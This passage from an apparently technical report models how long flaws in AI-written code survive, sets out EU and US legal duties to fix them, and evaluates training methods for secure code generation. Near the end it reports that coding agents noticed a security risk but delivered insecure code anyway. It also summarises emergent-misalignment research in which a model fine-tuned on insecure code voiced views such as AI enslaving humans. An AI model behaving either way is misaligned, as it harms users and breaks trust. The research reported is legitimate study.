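An inflow of 1,000 flaws a year therefore leads to a stock of about 1,630. Of these, 720 are in abandoned code.

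This stock takes a long time to build up. Ten years after a steady inflow begins, it is about 1,200. The formula also fails while the inflow is growing, as it has been for AI-written code. If the inflow grows exponentially at a rate g per year, the stock in the long run is

current yearly inflow × [w₁/(r₁ + g) + w₂/(r₂ + g) + w₃/(r₃ + g)].

If the inflow doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the bracket is 0.36 years instead of 1.63. Multiplying the rough estimate of 12,000 merged security issues a month, or 144,000 a year, by 0.36 would then give about 52,000 scanner warnings now present. If the inflow stayed at 144,000 a year, the stock would climb towards 235,000.

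Under the same model, if assistants stopped adding flaws, for example because a better training method had worked perfectly, about 750 of the steady stock of 1,630 flaws would still be present five years later. Of those, 510 would be in abandoned code.

### How much each input changes the answer

Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest of the example unchanged. Any flaws added to the maintained or abandoned group come from the group removed early, so the total stays at 1,000.

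| Input | Range tried | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | none | 95 | 43 |
| Lasting fraction, including abandoned code | 15% to 50% | 65 to 169 | 34 to 65 |
| Share of all flaws in abandoned code | 2% to 10% | 73 to 130 | 28 to 68 |
| Abandoned programs switched off each year | 30% to 5% | 68 to 98 | 19 to 48 |
| Mean lifetime in maintained code | 2.6 to 7 years | 65 to 133 | 29 to 73 |
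| Copying, new copies per copy per year | 0 to 0.1 | 95 to 133 | 43 to 73 |
| Update lag | none, to 18 months with a tenth of users never updating | 95 to 136 | 43 to 70 |

The first four inputs change how many flaws remain in the original code. Copying adds flaws elsewhere, so its row counts copies. The analyst accounts for copying by subtracting the copying rate b from the maintained group's removal rate r. In this example, copying at a rate of 0.1 has almost the same effect as raising the mean lifetime from 4.1 to seven years. The analyst can't tell from a count of flaws over time whether flaws are being copied or lasting longer, although the remedies differ.

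The last row counts exposure, so a flaw that half of its users have fixed counts as half a flaw. It assumes that every flaw in the maintained group is in a published package and that the flaws removed early never reach a release. If m is the mean lifetime in the source and u the mean update lag, the share of users still exposed after t years is

[m·exp(−t/m) − u·exp(−t/u)] / (m − u).

With a mean of 4.1 years before insecure code is fixed and a mean lag of 1.5 years before users install the fix, 45 percent of the insecure code is still in use after five years, compared with 30 percent without the lag. Including users who never update raises this share to 50 percent.

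The lasting fraction has the largest effect on the forecast at five years. By ten years, most flaws in maintained code are gone, and the two inputs for abandoned code have the largest effect if they change together. If 2 percent of flaws are in abandoned code and 30 percent of those programs are switched off each year, 18 flaws remain after ten years, compared with 77 if the figures are 10 percent and 5 percent.

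The removal rate for maintained code also comes from human-written software. Xia and Miller's interval for changed lines is 0.85 to 1.45 times the human rate. If AI-written flaws disappeared at those rates, the base figure of 95 after five years would lie between 70 and 106. Most rows in the table change the figure by more than that, so using human data may not be the weakest part of the forecast. But the interval covers only active projects, and an edited line can keep its flaw.

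The average lifetime also depends on how projects are weighted. In the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, Linux, Firefox and Chromium accounted for 77 percent of the CVEs with a known fix. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days across all CVEs, but 1,943 days when each project counted equally. Most AI-written flaws are probably in projects very different from Linux or a web browser, which is a reason to use a lifetime longer than 1,501 days. The smaller projects in that study were still well known, so even the higher figure may not suit a little-used web application.

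### Giving a range

A single figure such as "43 flaws after ten years" does not show this uncertainty. The crudest way to calculate a range is to set the first four inputs all to their most favourable values, then all to their least favourable, which gives 22 to 273 flaws after five years and 3 to 156 after ten. These ranges are too wide to be useful, because the inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction.

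A better method is to simulate. The analyst draws each input at random from its range, computes the survivors, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 80 percent of results. A shortcut gives a similar answer if the inputs are independent. For ten years, the four high values, taken one at a time, multiply the base figure of 43 by 1.52, 1.59, 1.12 and 1.71. Squaring the natural logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum gives 0.83, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3, or about 98 flaws. The low values give a factor of 0.36, or about 15 flaws. For five years, the range is about 48 to 199.

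The forecast would then be that, of 1,000 merged flaws, about 95 remain in the original code after five years (plausibly 50 to 200) and about 40 after ten (plausibly 15 to 100). The ranges in parentheses depend on input ranges that were chosen by judgement, not taken from a dataset.

AI bug-finding is better shown as a separate scenario because nobody knows whether the faster removal of 2026 will last. Averaging the two scenarios would give a figure that describes neither. In the faster scenario, the central figures are 42 after five years and 25 after ten.

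When the analyst does have data for an input, treating each flaw as independent overstates the precision of the estimate, because flaws in one project tend to disappear together. Gurov found that, among lines added in the same commit and later deleted, two thirds were deleted together in a single commit. Allowing for related lines within a repository made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. To estimate the lasting fraction, the analyst should therefore resample whole projects. If the data cover 200 projects, the analyst draws 200 of them at random in each round, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the fraction. The spread of the results over many rounds measures the uncertainty.

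### Common errors and how they show

Five mistakes can change the example by more than most of the input ranges do.

| Error | Example, left after 5 years instead of 95 | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing clocks: using the 34-day median from public trace to last fix as a half-life | 35 | Developers keep fixing flaws much older than the forecast allows |
| Counting warnings as vulnerabilities | 95 warnings, of which perhaps 10 to 53 are vulnerabilities | Hand checks confirm only part of a sample |
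| One exponential for everything, with the correct mean of 1.63 years | 47 | The forecast is too high early and too low late |
| Ignoring truncation: using a one-year mean from AI flaws found so far | 37 | The estimated lifetime rises each time the data cover another year |
| Extrapolating from one year of AI data | 0 or 204 | Curves that fit the year equally well disagree later |

The 34-day figure from Przymus and colleagues leaves out the years before a flaw has a CVE. Writing the start and stop events beside each input keeps a figure like this from being mistaken for a flaw's full lifetime. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* measures from the release of a library version to the publication of a vulnerability in it, so its curves can't replace the source lifetimes here without adjustment.

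The range for warnings uses the shares confirmed as vulnerabilities in two earlier cases, 11 percent at curl and 56 percent in the vibe-coded applications. The analyst should check samples of both new and surviving warnings, because real vulnerabilities may disappear at a different rate from false alarms.

A single exponential with the right mean predicts 542 survivors after one year and 2 after ten, compared with 204 and 43 for the three groups combined. Plotting the logarithm of survivors against time shows the problem early, because a mixture of removal rates gives a line that drops steeply and then flattens, while a single constant rate gives a straight line.

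Truncation is easier to miss, but Qu's figures for kernel bugs can help detect it. Bugs fixed in 2025 had a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years over the full history since 2005. Qu treats the 2025 figure as biased by ancient bugs, but the full-history figure is biased too, because no bug could be old in the early years of the record. If bugs arrive at a steady rate, those fixed in a single late year give nearly the right mean. A gap between the two figures is therefore a sign that truncation has lowered the full-history mean. The 2025 figure could still be too high if new tools were clearing a backlog that year.

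The last error can make a forecast too low or too high. In the example, 204 flaws remain after one year. An analyst would predict that none remain after five years by assuming that the same share disappears each year, or that all 204 remain by assuming that the survivors are permanent. It is hard to tell from early data how many will last. At nine months, 21.6 percent of flaws remain in the base case and 16.8 percent in the case with faster search, a gap smaller than the nine-point spread between age groups in Liu and colleagues' data.

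If a forecast tracks lines of code as a substitute for flaws, an edited or moved line can look deleted. In Gurov's data, half of all lines disappeared within 1.3 years when moves and rewrites counted as deletions, and within 3.0 years when the tracking followed each line through its changes. The shorter figure would make flaws look short-lived. An early version of Gurov's analysis had an error in the opposite direction. It kept counting lines as "at risk of deletion" for an average of 1,081 days after someone had rewritten them, which made some kinds of line look less likely to be deleted than they were. Only comparing the database query with the definition in the paper revealed the error. A flaw tracker needs the same check on how it handles renamed files and repositories that vanish from GitHub. The program in a vanished repository may still be running, so its flaws should count as censored.

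Gurov checked 22 published studies of code lifetimes and found that 20 treated every way code can disappear as the same event. None accounted for lines in the same project being related, and none of the three that built a predictive model tested it on later data.

### Testing the forecast on later data

A forecast should be tested on data that could not have been used to build it. The analyst picks a cutoff date, say 1 July 2025, and estimates the weights and removal rates using only events up to that date. The analyst then predicts how many flaws merged in each later month will remain a year after merging, and compares the prediction with the actual count.

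The model needs to be tested at several cutoff dates, because a single one could make it look useless or fairly good. Gurov used five, from July 2022 to July 2024, and tested each model on lines written in the following six months. Scores for ranking removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects happened to be deleting code at the time.

Splitting the data at random instead of by date makes a model look better than it is. When Gurov randomly divided lines from one half-year into training and test sets by file, the model ranked removals correctly 83 percent of the time. When it was trained on earlier lines and tested on that same half-year, the figure was 72 percent. Lines from the same commit are often removed or kept together, and the random split had put lines from some commits in both sets.

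Truncation can affect even a test on later data. Qu trained a model on Linux commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. It caught 92 percent of those that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the safe ones. But the data end in January 2026, so a 2024 commit with a bug not found by then would count as safe. The true detection rate could be lower, because bugs that take years to find may also be harder to recognise.

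The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions. For each flaw, the analyst subtracts the outcome (1 if the flaw is still present, 0 if not) from the predicted probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose 260 of 1,000 flaws remain after a year. The three-group forecast gave each flaw a 20.4 percent chance of remaining and scores 0.196. The single exponential gave 54.2 percent and scores 0.272. The three-group score is close to the 0.192 that a forecast of exactly 26 percent would get. Ranges need testing too. If the analyst publishes 80 percent ranges for many projects, about 80 percent of those ranges should contain the true count.

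Forecasts for young software may do poorly on such tests. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) reports that, in a back-test on web browsers, several standard models could predict discoveries three months ahead for versions about a year old. At most one model was adequate for predictions six or twelve months ahead. These models predict how many vulnerabilities people will find, which depends on search effort, so the result applies only loosely to how long flaws survive.

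No one can check a ten-year forecast for AI-written code before the mid-2030s, but an analyst can test the method on old human-written code. The analyst runs today's scanner on commits from 2014 or 2015, follows the warnings through their first year only, and fits the three groups to that year's data. The analyst then predicts how many warnings remain in 2026 and counts them. A large error would show that a year of data can't support a ten-year forecast, even where the full record exists. An accurate prediction would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence about small applications, because few people published them on GitHub in 2015.

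### The measurement that would help most

The survival rate of merged security issues alone would be the most useful new figure for forecasts of about five years, because the lasting fraction affects forecasts most at that range. Researchers could measure it with little effort by repeating Liu and colleagues' check for security issues only and leaving out unmerged branches.

Beyond five years, the forecast depends mainly on abandoned code, and more so if AI tools clear the flaws from maintained projects. Measuring how quickly abandoned programs with flaws go offline would therefore change the result most. Tracking 200 of them for a year would be enough to narrow down the rate. If owners switch off 5 percent a year, about 10 programs will disappear, give or take 6. At 30 percent, about 60 will, give or take 13. These ranges don't overlap. In the example, 48 flaws survive after ten years at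 the 5 percent rate and 19 at the 30 percent rate.

Forecasters could also use the same sample to estimate how many flaws no search has found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a method, known as the Lincoln index, that compares two independent searches of the same code. If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. The teams have found 90 between them, so about 60 are still hidden. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. This is likely when both use similar AI models, so one search should rely on human auditors. The method also works poorly on code that changes quickly, but this matters little for abandoned programs, which don't change.

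## Deciding who must fix the flaws, and for how long

Of the 1,000 merged flaws in the worked example, about 95 remain after five years, 59 of them in maintained projects and 35 in abandoned ones. A law or contract can oblige the owner of a maintained project to remove its flaws, but an abandoned project may have nobody left to oblige. Any division of the work must also specify how long each duty lasts, because a flaw can outlive both the model that wrote it and the company that shipped it.

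### The parties

The Copilot query in Data Formulator involved most of the parties who could be responsible for such a flaw. A maintainer asked for the feature and decided what to merge. Microsoft ships the program, and its subsidiary GitHub is the assistant's vendor. The developer of the language model that wrote the query may be a different company, since Copilot offers models from several. In many open-source projects, unpaid volunteers maintain the code and other companies ship products built on it.

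These parties know different things. The developer who accepts the code knows what the program is for and whether strangers can reach the query. The firm that ships it may know who has installed it. The maintainer controls the main version but can't see most of the copies. The vendor has whatever prompts and answers it has kept, and the model developer can test whether the model writes the same flaw again.

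### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The product can be software, hardware or a component. The act covers only products supplied commercially, but a free program can qualify, for instance if users must provide personal data that the supplier uses for other purposes. A person who has an assistant write a phone app and sells it under their own name for two euros is therefore a manufacturer.

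Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform the affected users. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), this duty extends to products on the market before the main rules start.

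Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check third-party components, report any flaw they find in one to its maintainer, and share any fix they write. They must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must stay available for ten years, or until support ends if that is later. A manufacturer may fix only the newest version, provided users of older versions can upgrade to it for free.

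These dates have held so far. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports a two-month delay, but to the drafting of technical standards. The Commission also adopted guidance on the act in July, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that this guidance is not legally binding.

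Much AI-written code falls outside the act. The act exempts open-source software that its developers do not monetise, and anyone who contributes code to an open-source project they are not responsible for. Foundations that support commercially used open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. The act covers websites only if they support the functions of a product, as the server behind a phone app does. Most of the web applications that Deng and colleagues audited would therefore probably be exempt, although they contain the kind of code that owners are most likely to abandon.

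The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a right to compensation even if the manufacturer was not at fault. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, adds that a lack of security updates could trigger this liability. A manufacturer that could have supplied the missing update can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it was sold.

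Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, or the destruction or corruption of private data. A data leak alone does not qualify, because the data are still intact, but the most common vulnerability in the vibe-coded applications gave people access to data they should not have seen. Victims of such a leak would usually have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. The right to claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

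US federal rules apply to the users of software. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 in June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The directive sets civilian federal agencies' deadlines for fixing a flaw based on four risk factors: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all sixteen combinations of these factors, which reduce to five rules.

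| Risk factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other factor | 14 days |
| Internet exposure plus either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next major upgrade |

In October, agencies had only days to repair flaws in PHP, a language for writing websites, that attackers were already using, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026) reports that agencies may also disable the software or take it off the internet. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, describes the timelines as "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds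 that the directive doesn't bind contractors directly and that its guidance doesn't deal with flaws for which no patch exists. Most AI-written flaws have no patch because nobody has found them yet.

Contracts add little protection for customers. Vendors of AI assistants have generally supplied generated code without a warranty and left customers to check it. Several large vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output, but that promise does not cover security flaws. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can remove a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, though a vendor and a business customer can still agree which of them ultimately bears the cost.

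### Whether the law reaches the model developer

Neither European law has a specific rule for insecure code that an assistant writes for a customer, so responsibility for fixing it depends on general definitions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a coding assistant is itself a product, and its vendor must repair flaws in the assistant, such as one that lets an attacker take over the developer's computer. An unsafe database query in the customer's program is a flaw in the customer's product, and the customer must fix it because it markets the program. A regulator could perhaps treat the generated code as a component that the vendor supplied, but the vendor doesn't market the query as a product, and the customer would still be responsible for the whole program.

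The liability directive leaves more room for a claim. According to DataGuidance's *EU* bulletin on the directive's publication, developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items that become part of a product. If insecure generated code in a smart lock let in a burglar who damaged the home, the owner could sue the lock's manufacturer. The owner could also argue that the code was a defective component produced by the assistant's vendor or model developer.

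The vendor would have two defences. It could deny that it put this code on the market as a product, or it could rely on the exemption for component makers when the defect comes from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions, because a prompt looks much like an instruction. Blaming the customer's poor review would not help, since a third party's failure does not reduce a liable company's responsibility towards the victim. No court can have settled this yet, because the directive applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December.

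For now, whoever ships insecure code from an AI model takes on legal duties, while the model's developer faces at most an untested claim. That claim would cover only the harms the directive lists, so a business whose customer database was stolen could not bring it.

### Five years of support against a mean of 1,501 days

At the historical mean lifetime, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after five years is

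exp(−1,826 / 1,501) = 0.30.

The 30 percent figure is based on the assumptions that every flaw was already present when support began, that its chance of removal stayed constant, and that developers remove flaws as quickly as in the eleven C and C++ projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. It is not corrected for flaws that nobody found. It covers only the lasting flaws in maintained code, the group of 200 in the worked example, and leaves out the larger number that disappear within months.

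Developers keep adding code during the support period, and a flaw from its final year has had little time to be found. If flaws enter at a steady rate over the five years, with a mean lifetime of m years, the share still present at the end is

(m/5) · [1 − exp(−5/m)].

The table compares both cases for the mean lifetimes used earlier. The first row shows the scenario where AI tools cut the half-life to one year.

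| Mean lifetime | Present at the start: share left after 5 years | Added steadily: share left after 5 years | Years until 90% of a batch is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 3% | 28% | 3.3 |
| 2.6 years | 15% | 44% | 6.0 |
| 4.1 years | 30% | 58% | 9.5 |
| 7 years | 49% | 71% | 16.1 |

At the historical mean, more than half of the lasting flaws that developers add during a five-year support period are still there when it ends. The minimum support period matters less for software whose maker keeps releasing new versions, because those releases continue to bring fixes. It matters most for discontinued products and for devices that people keep using after the maker stops updating them.

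Each extra year of support removes fewer flaws. Of 100 flaws present at the start, a sixth year would remove about six more and a tenth year about two. Searching hard enough to double the removal rate would leave 9 percent after five years, the same as ten years at the old rate. A duty to search old code regularly could therefore replace several years of extra support, but only if the manufacturer has enough staff to confirm and fix what it finds.

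The American deadlines instead shorten the time users take to install a fix. Suppose a flaw stays in the source for 1,501 days and users then take 18 months on average to install the fix. Cutting those 18 months to three days shortens the total by 27 percent but leaves the 1,501 days unchanged. Those 18 months are the most dangerous because attackers can study the published fix, so the deadline may prevent more harm than the percentage suggests.

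None of these duties ensures that abandoned code gets fixed. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that is closing down to warn the authorities and its users beforehand, but nobody has to take over the repairs. In the worked example, 25 of the 43 flaws left after ten years are in abandoned projects, so a longer support period would leave most of the longest-lasting flaws unfixed.

### Labels, notices, rescans and funds

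The simplest of several possible measures beyond the present rules would be a lasting label on AI-written code. The Linux kernel project, in its guidance on coding assistants, already asks contributors to name the AI tool and model that helped with a change. Hosting platforms would have to preserve this label when they squash a pull request into one commit. Manufacturers could also copy it into the software bill of materials, the list of components that the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to keep.

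Labels are easy to add because the tool can write them automatically. But users can delete them, and a function loses its label when someone pastes it into another program. It is also hard to decide how to label a function that a person has half rewritten. Attackers could use labels to see which model wrote a program, then try to exploit that model's usual mistakes. Labels don't fix flaws, but they help an owner who learns of a recurring flaw to find the affected code, so labels are most useful together with notices.

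A notice would work like a product recall. When a vendor or an outside researcher confirms that a model repeatedly produces a particular flaw, the vendor would publish the pattern, the affected model versions and dates, and a search rule for finding the flaw. It would also notify customers who used those versions. Manufacturers' existing duty to inform users of an exploited vulnerability is a precedent, although it covers one product at a time. European law also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team, and reporting doesn't itself increase their liability. A vendor could use that channel to report the affected products it can identify.

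Publishing a notice takes little work, but checking the code may take a lot. If a vendor notifies 10,000 customers, one in ten has the flaw, and each check takes half an hour, the customers spend 5,000 hours finding 1,000 flaws, or five hours per flaw. A good search rule would cut that time sharply for simple patterns, but less for missing access checks. Publishing the rule would also help attackers, so vendors would need to warn the customers they can reach before they publish it.

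Someone also has to decide when a flaw is frequent enough for a notice. In the replay test by Deng and colleagues, the same model repeated old flaws in 11 to 46 percent of runs depending on the wording of the prompt, so a vendor could always blame the prompt. A regulator could avoid that dispute by fixing the prompts and a threshold in advance, say 20 percent. More runs would make the measured rate more precise. With 100 independent runs, a model whose true rate is 20 percent will usually score between 12 and 28 percent. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 17.5 to 22.5 percent.

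Vendors could go further and rescan the code their assistants wrote as newer models and rules appear. At the rates in the Contrast Security example from the earlier discussion of AI bug-finding, rescanning a billion lines would cost a vendor roughly $175,000 for the scan and $71 million for the review. The vendor could leave the review to customers, but each customer would then receive many unconfirmed warnings.

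It is better for the vendor to scan the current code than its records of what the assistant proposed, but it needs access to that code. Developers reject or rewrite much of what the assistant proposes, and fewer than a quarter of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were still present when they checked. Scanning old output would mostly turn up flaws that are already gone.

Privacy makes both versions harder. Business customers often want the vendor to delete their prompts and code quickly, and a vendor that complies has nothing left to rescan. A vendor that keeps everything holds private code and, after the scan, a list of its flaws, which would attract thieves. A safer design runs the check on the customer's side. The vendor sends out the search rule, and the assistant applies it the next time somebody opens the project, so neither the code nor the findings need to leave the customer's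 systems. The check never runs on projects that nobody opens again. To send notices, the vendor could keep only the account, the date and the model version.

Funds for unmaintained projects would address some of those. Germany's government-financed Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for work on widely used open-source components. Money could also come from a levy on assistant vendors or from fines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states should consider spending fines on cybersecurity, although the Act's examples are training, support for small businesses and public awareness. The liability directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate people when nobody liable can pay, but those schemes do not fix the flaw.

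Money for repairs would achieve the most in widely used packages, because a few flawed packages can affect much of a registry. Even for those packages, someone needs the right to publish a new version under the old name, or the fix stays in a fork that existing users never see.

A fund could not repair abandoned small applications one by one. At the earlier rough figure of two million newly abandoned applications a year, spending one hour on each would occupy about 1,250 engineers working 1,600 hours a year, and most of the applications would probably not be worth the time. Switching them off is more realistic. A company that both builds and hosts applications could scan them, warn the owner of a dangerous one and take it offline if nobody answers within, say, 90 days. In the worked example, about 7 percent of abandoned programs go offline each year, and 43 flaws are left after ten years.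 Raising that share to 30 percent would leave 19, and few other changes to the example matter as much. The host might shut down something that people still rely on, so it would need a simple way for the owner to restore the application.

### How much the vendor should owe

The main argument for giving vendors more responsibility is that they can see when a flaw is repeated across customers. If an assistant writes the same unsafe query in 1,000 unrelated programs, each developer sees one mistake, and only the vendor, or somebody with similar access, can see all 1,000. A vendor can also act for all its customers at once. In the replay test, asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate of repeated flaws, and a vendor could build a similar instruction into the assistant. Agents in that test sometimes noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, and it is hard to put the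 whole blame on a customer who may never have been told.

One argument against making the vendor fix the flaws is that the customer chose the task, accepted the answer and put the program online. Whether a pattern is exploitable also often depends on facts the vendor can't see, as with the Data Formulator query, and the vendor can't deploy a fix. The Linux guidance is consistent with this view, because the person who submits a change must review any AI-written code in it and take responsibility for it.

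Vendor duties might also make developers careless. Suppose 100 flaws reach review, reviewers catch 40, and 60 get through. If a new duty leads the vendor to remove 30 flaws beforehand, reviewers see only 70. They would have to catch more than 10 of those, or about 14 percent, for fewer flaws to get through than before. If they trusted the vendor so much that their catch rate fell below that, more flaws would get through.

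The more flaws reviewers catch today, the more serious this objection is. In the security-related pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied, maintainers merged flawed ones about as often as the rest, though they may have judged some scanner warnings harmless. If reviewers catch only 5 flaws in 100, the vendor's 30 are worth having even if review stops altogether. The objection is therefore weakest for vibe-coded applications, where often nobody reviews the code, and strongest for the well-run projects that need the vendor's help least.

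Responsibility can reasonably be divided according to who has the information. The firm that ships a program should stay responsible for all of it, including the AI-written parts, because only that firm can judge the context and release a fix. The AI assistant's vendor should do what the firm cannot: test for recurring flaws, issue a notice when it confirms one, and provide a rule for finding it in code. If the vendor also hosts the application, it should warn owners and switch off dangerous programs that nobody maintains. Vendors would have no general duty to repair customers' code, which they could rarely do.

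The vendor's duty should continue after it retires the model. Companies replace their models within a year or two, but if flaws last as long on average as they have historically, about 30 percent of a model's lasting flaws are still present five years after it wrote them, and 9 percent after ten. A ten-year duty would match the period for which European manufacturers must keep security updates available. Keeping a list of known patterns and the dates of each model for that long costs little.

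Open-weight models don't fit this arrangement well. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so they see neither the prompts nor the output, and they can't withdraw copies that people already have. They can still test the model and publish search rules on its download page. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can take on all of the vendor's duties. Strict duties for vendors alone might push some users towards running models themselves, where nobody would send them a notice, which is a reason to make the duties easy to meet.

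Notices to customers and searches by label both fail when code has no trace of its origin. Searching for the insecure pattern itself still works, and the automated GitHub search for unsafe file access found its 1,756 cases that way. The duty to fix also still applies, because it makes the firm that ships a product responsible for all the code in it. Rules that depend on knowing which tool wrote a line should therefore only supplement the duties that apply to all code, at least until labels survive on most of what assistants write.

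## Deciding what to change in how code models are trained

A duty to fix flaws applies only to code that already exists. Training code models better would reduce the number of new flaws that need fixing.

Developers build a code model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of code and prose. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Developers can act against insecure code at each stage, and an assistant's vendor can add checks on the model's output.

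Any claim about these methods depends on how the researchers measured success. A program that returns a constant or skips the requested operation may have no security flaws, so a model can look safer by writing code that doesn't work. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts an answer as useful only if it passes every functional test and every security test. If 60 of a model's 100 answers work and 60 are secure, the number that are both could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

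### Filtering or labelling the training code

Filtering means running a scanner over the training code and dropping whatever it flags. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran the scanner Bandit over 113,811 Python functions, and it flagged 6 percent. They trained two copies of a small model, one on all the functions and one on those that passed, and gave both five tasks in which it is easy to introduce a flaw.

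When asked to look up a user in a database, the copy trained on unfiltered data pasted the name into the query, while the copy trained on filtered data used a placeholder, which is the safe method. Neither query would have run without corrections, and most of the other answers were too broken to judge. Both copies also started from a model that had already been pretrained on ordinary code. The result is weak evidence that filtering helps, and it can't be used to estimate how much.

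A filter removes only the insecure code that its scanner detects. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked about 40 pieces of model-written code by hand and found vulnerabilities in 21. Of those 21, the scanner Bandit had found three and CodeQL two.

Filtering also fails when the insecure practice is the usual one. According to *Broken by Default* (2026), models probably omit overflow checks when they allocate memory in C because nearly all public C code omits them. Removing every such example would leave little C code to train on.

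Labelling keeps insecure code in the training data but marks it, so that the model learns the difference and a developer can ask for secure code. SVEN, introduced in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), does something similar without new pretraining. It trains a short sequence of numbers, called a prefix, that goes in front of every prompt and pushes the model towards secure code, while the model itself stays unchanged.

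Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, repeated the original SVEN test with a small model, CodeGen. With the secure prefix, 93.7 percent of the model's answers passed CodeQL, but the share of ordinary coding tasks it solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent.

### Fine-tuning on secure and insecure pairs

SafeCoder changes the model's own weights. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, collected GitHub commits that fixed vulnerabilities and used CodeQL to confirm the fixes. Each training example has an instruction, the insecure program before the fix and the secure program after it. In one example, the instruction asks for a function that creates an encryption key. The two programs are identical except that the insecure one makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short, and the secure one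 makes a 2,048-bit key.

Training concentrates on the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure versions of a program, on average about 9 percent of it. For a token the model gives probability p, the penalty is −log p if the token is in the secure version and −log(1 − p) if it is in the insecure one. If the model gives the insecure "1024" a probability of 0.9 and the secure "2048" a probability of 0.1, both penalties are 2.3. If training reverses the probabilities, both penalties fall to 0.1. The researchers mix in ordinary instruction examples, five or twelve times as many, to preserve the model's other abilities.

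The share of secure answers rose from about 60 to about 90 percent, and the models did about as well as before on general coding tests. But those tests used different tasks from the security tests, so the results didn't show whether the secure answers worked.

Tessa and colleagues checked the same SafeCoder answers with a security scanner and with unit tests. CodeQL rated 64.8 percent of the answers secure, but only 3.0 percent passed unit tests for both function and security. The same paper gives 10.2 percent for a second count that also requires the scanners' approval. A stricter count can't be higher, so the true figure is uncertain, though both are far below 64.8 percent. The researchers didn't run the original model, CodeLlama, on these tasks, and its weakness may explain some of the poor result.

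Dai and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on 2,341 Python tasks. SVEN, SafeCoder and two other methods mostly lowered the share of answers that both worked and passed three scanners. Their figures imply that, on one set of tasks, the original DeepSeek-Coder gave 146 answers that worked but were insecure. SVEN turned 69 of these into secure answers that no longer worked, and in three quarters of those cases the model had left out the vulnerable code. SafeCoder broke 20 of the 146.

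Insecure examples also need careful handling because training on them can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, given to users without a warning, it gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced the same effect with bad medical and financial advice, even in very small models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and reversed it with a few hundred good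 examples. SafeCoder penalises the insecure version, so it is less likely to cause this effect than a data set that presents insecure code as a good answer.

### Preference training

Preference training also uses pairs, but it teaches the model to rank the two answers in each pair. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

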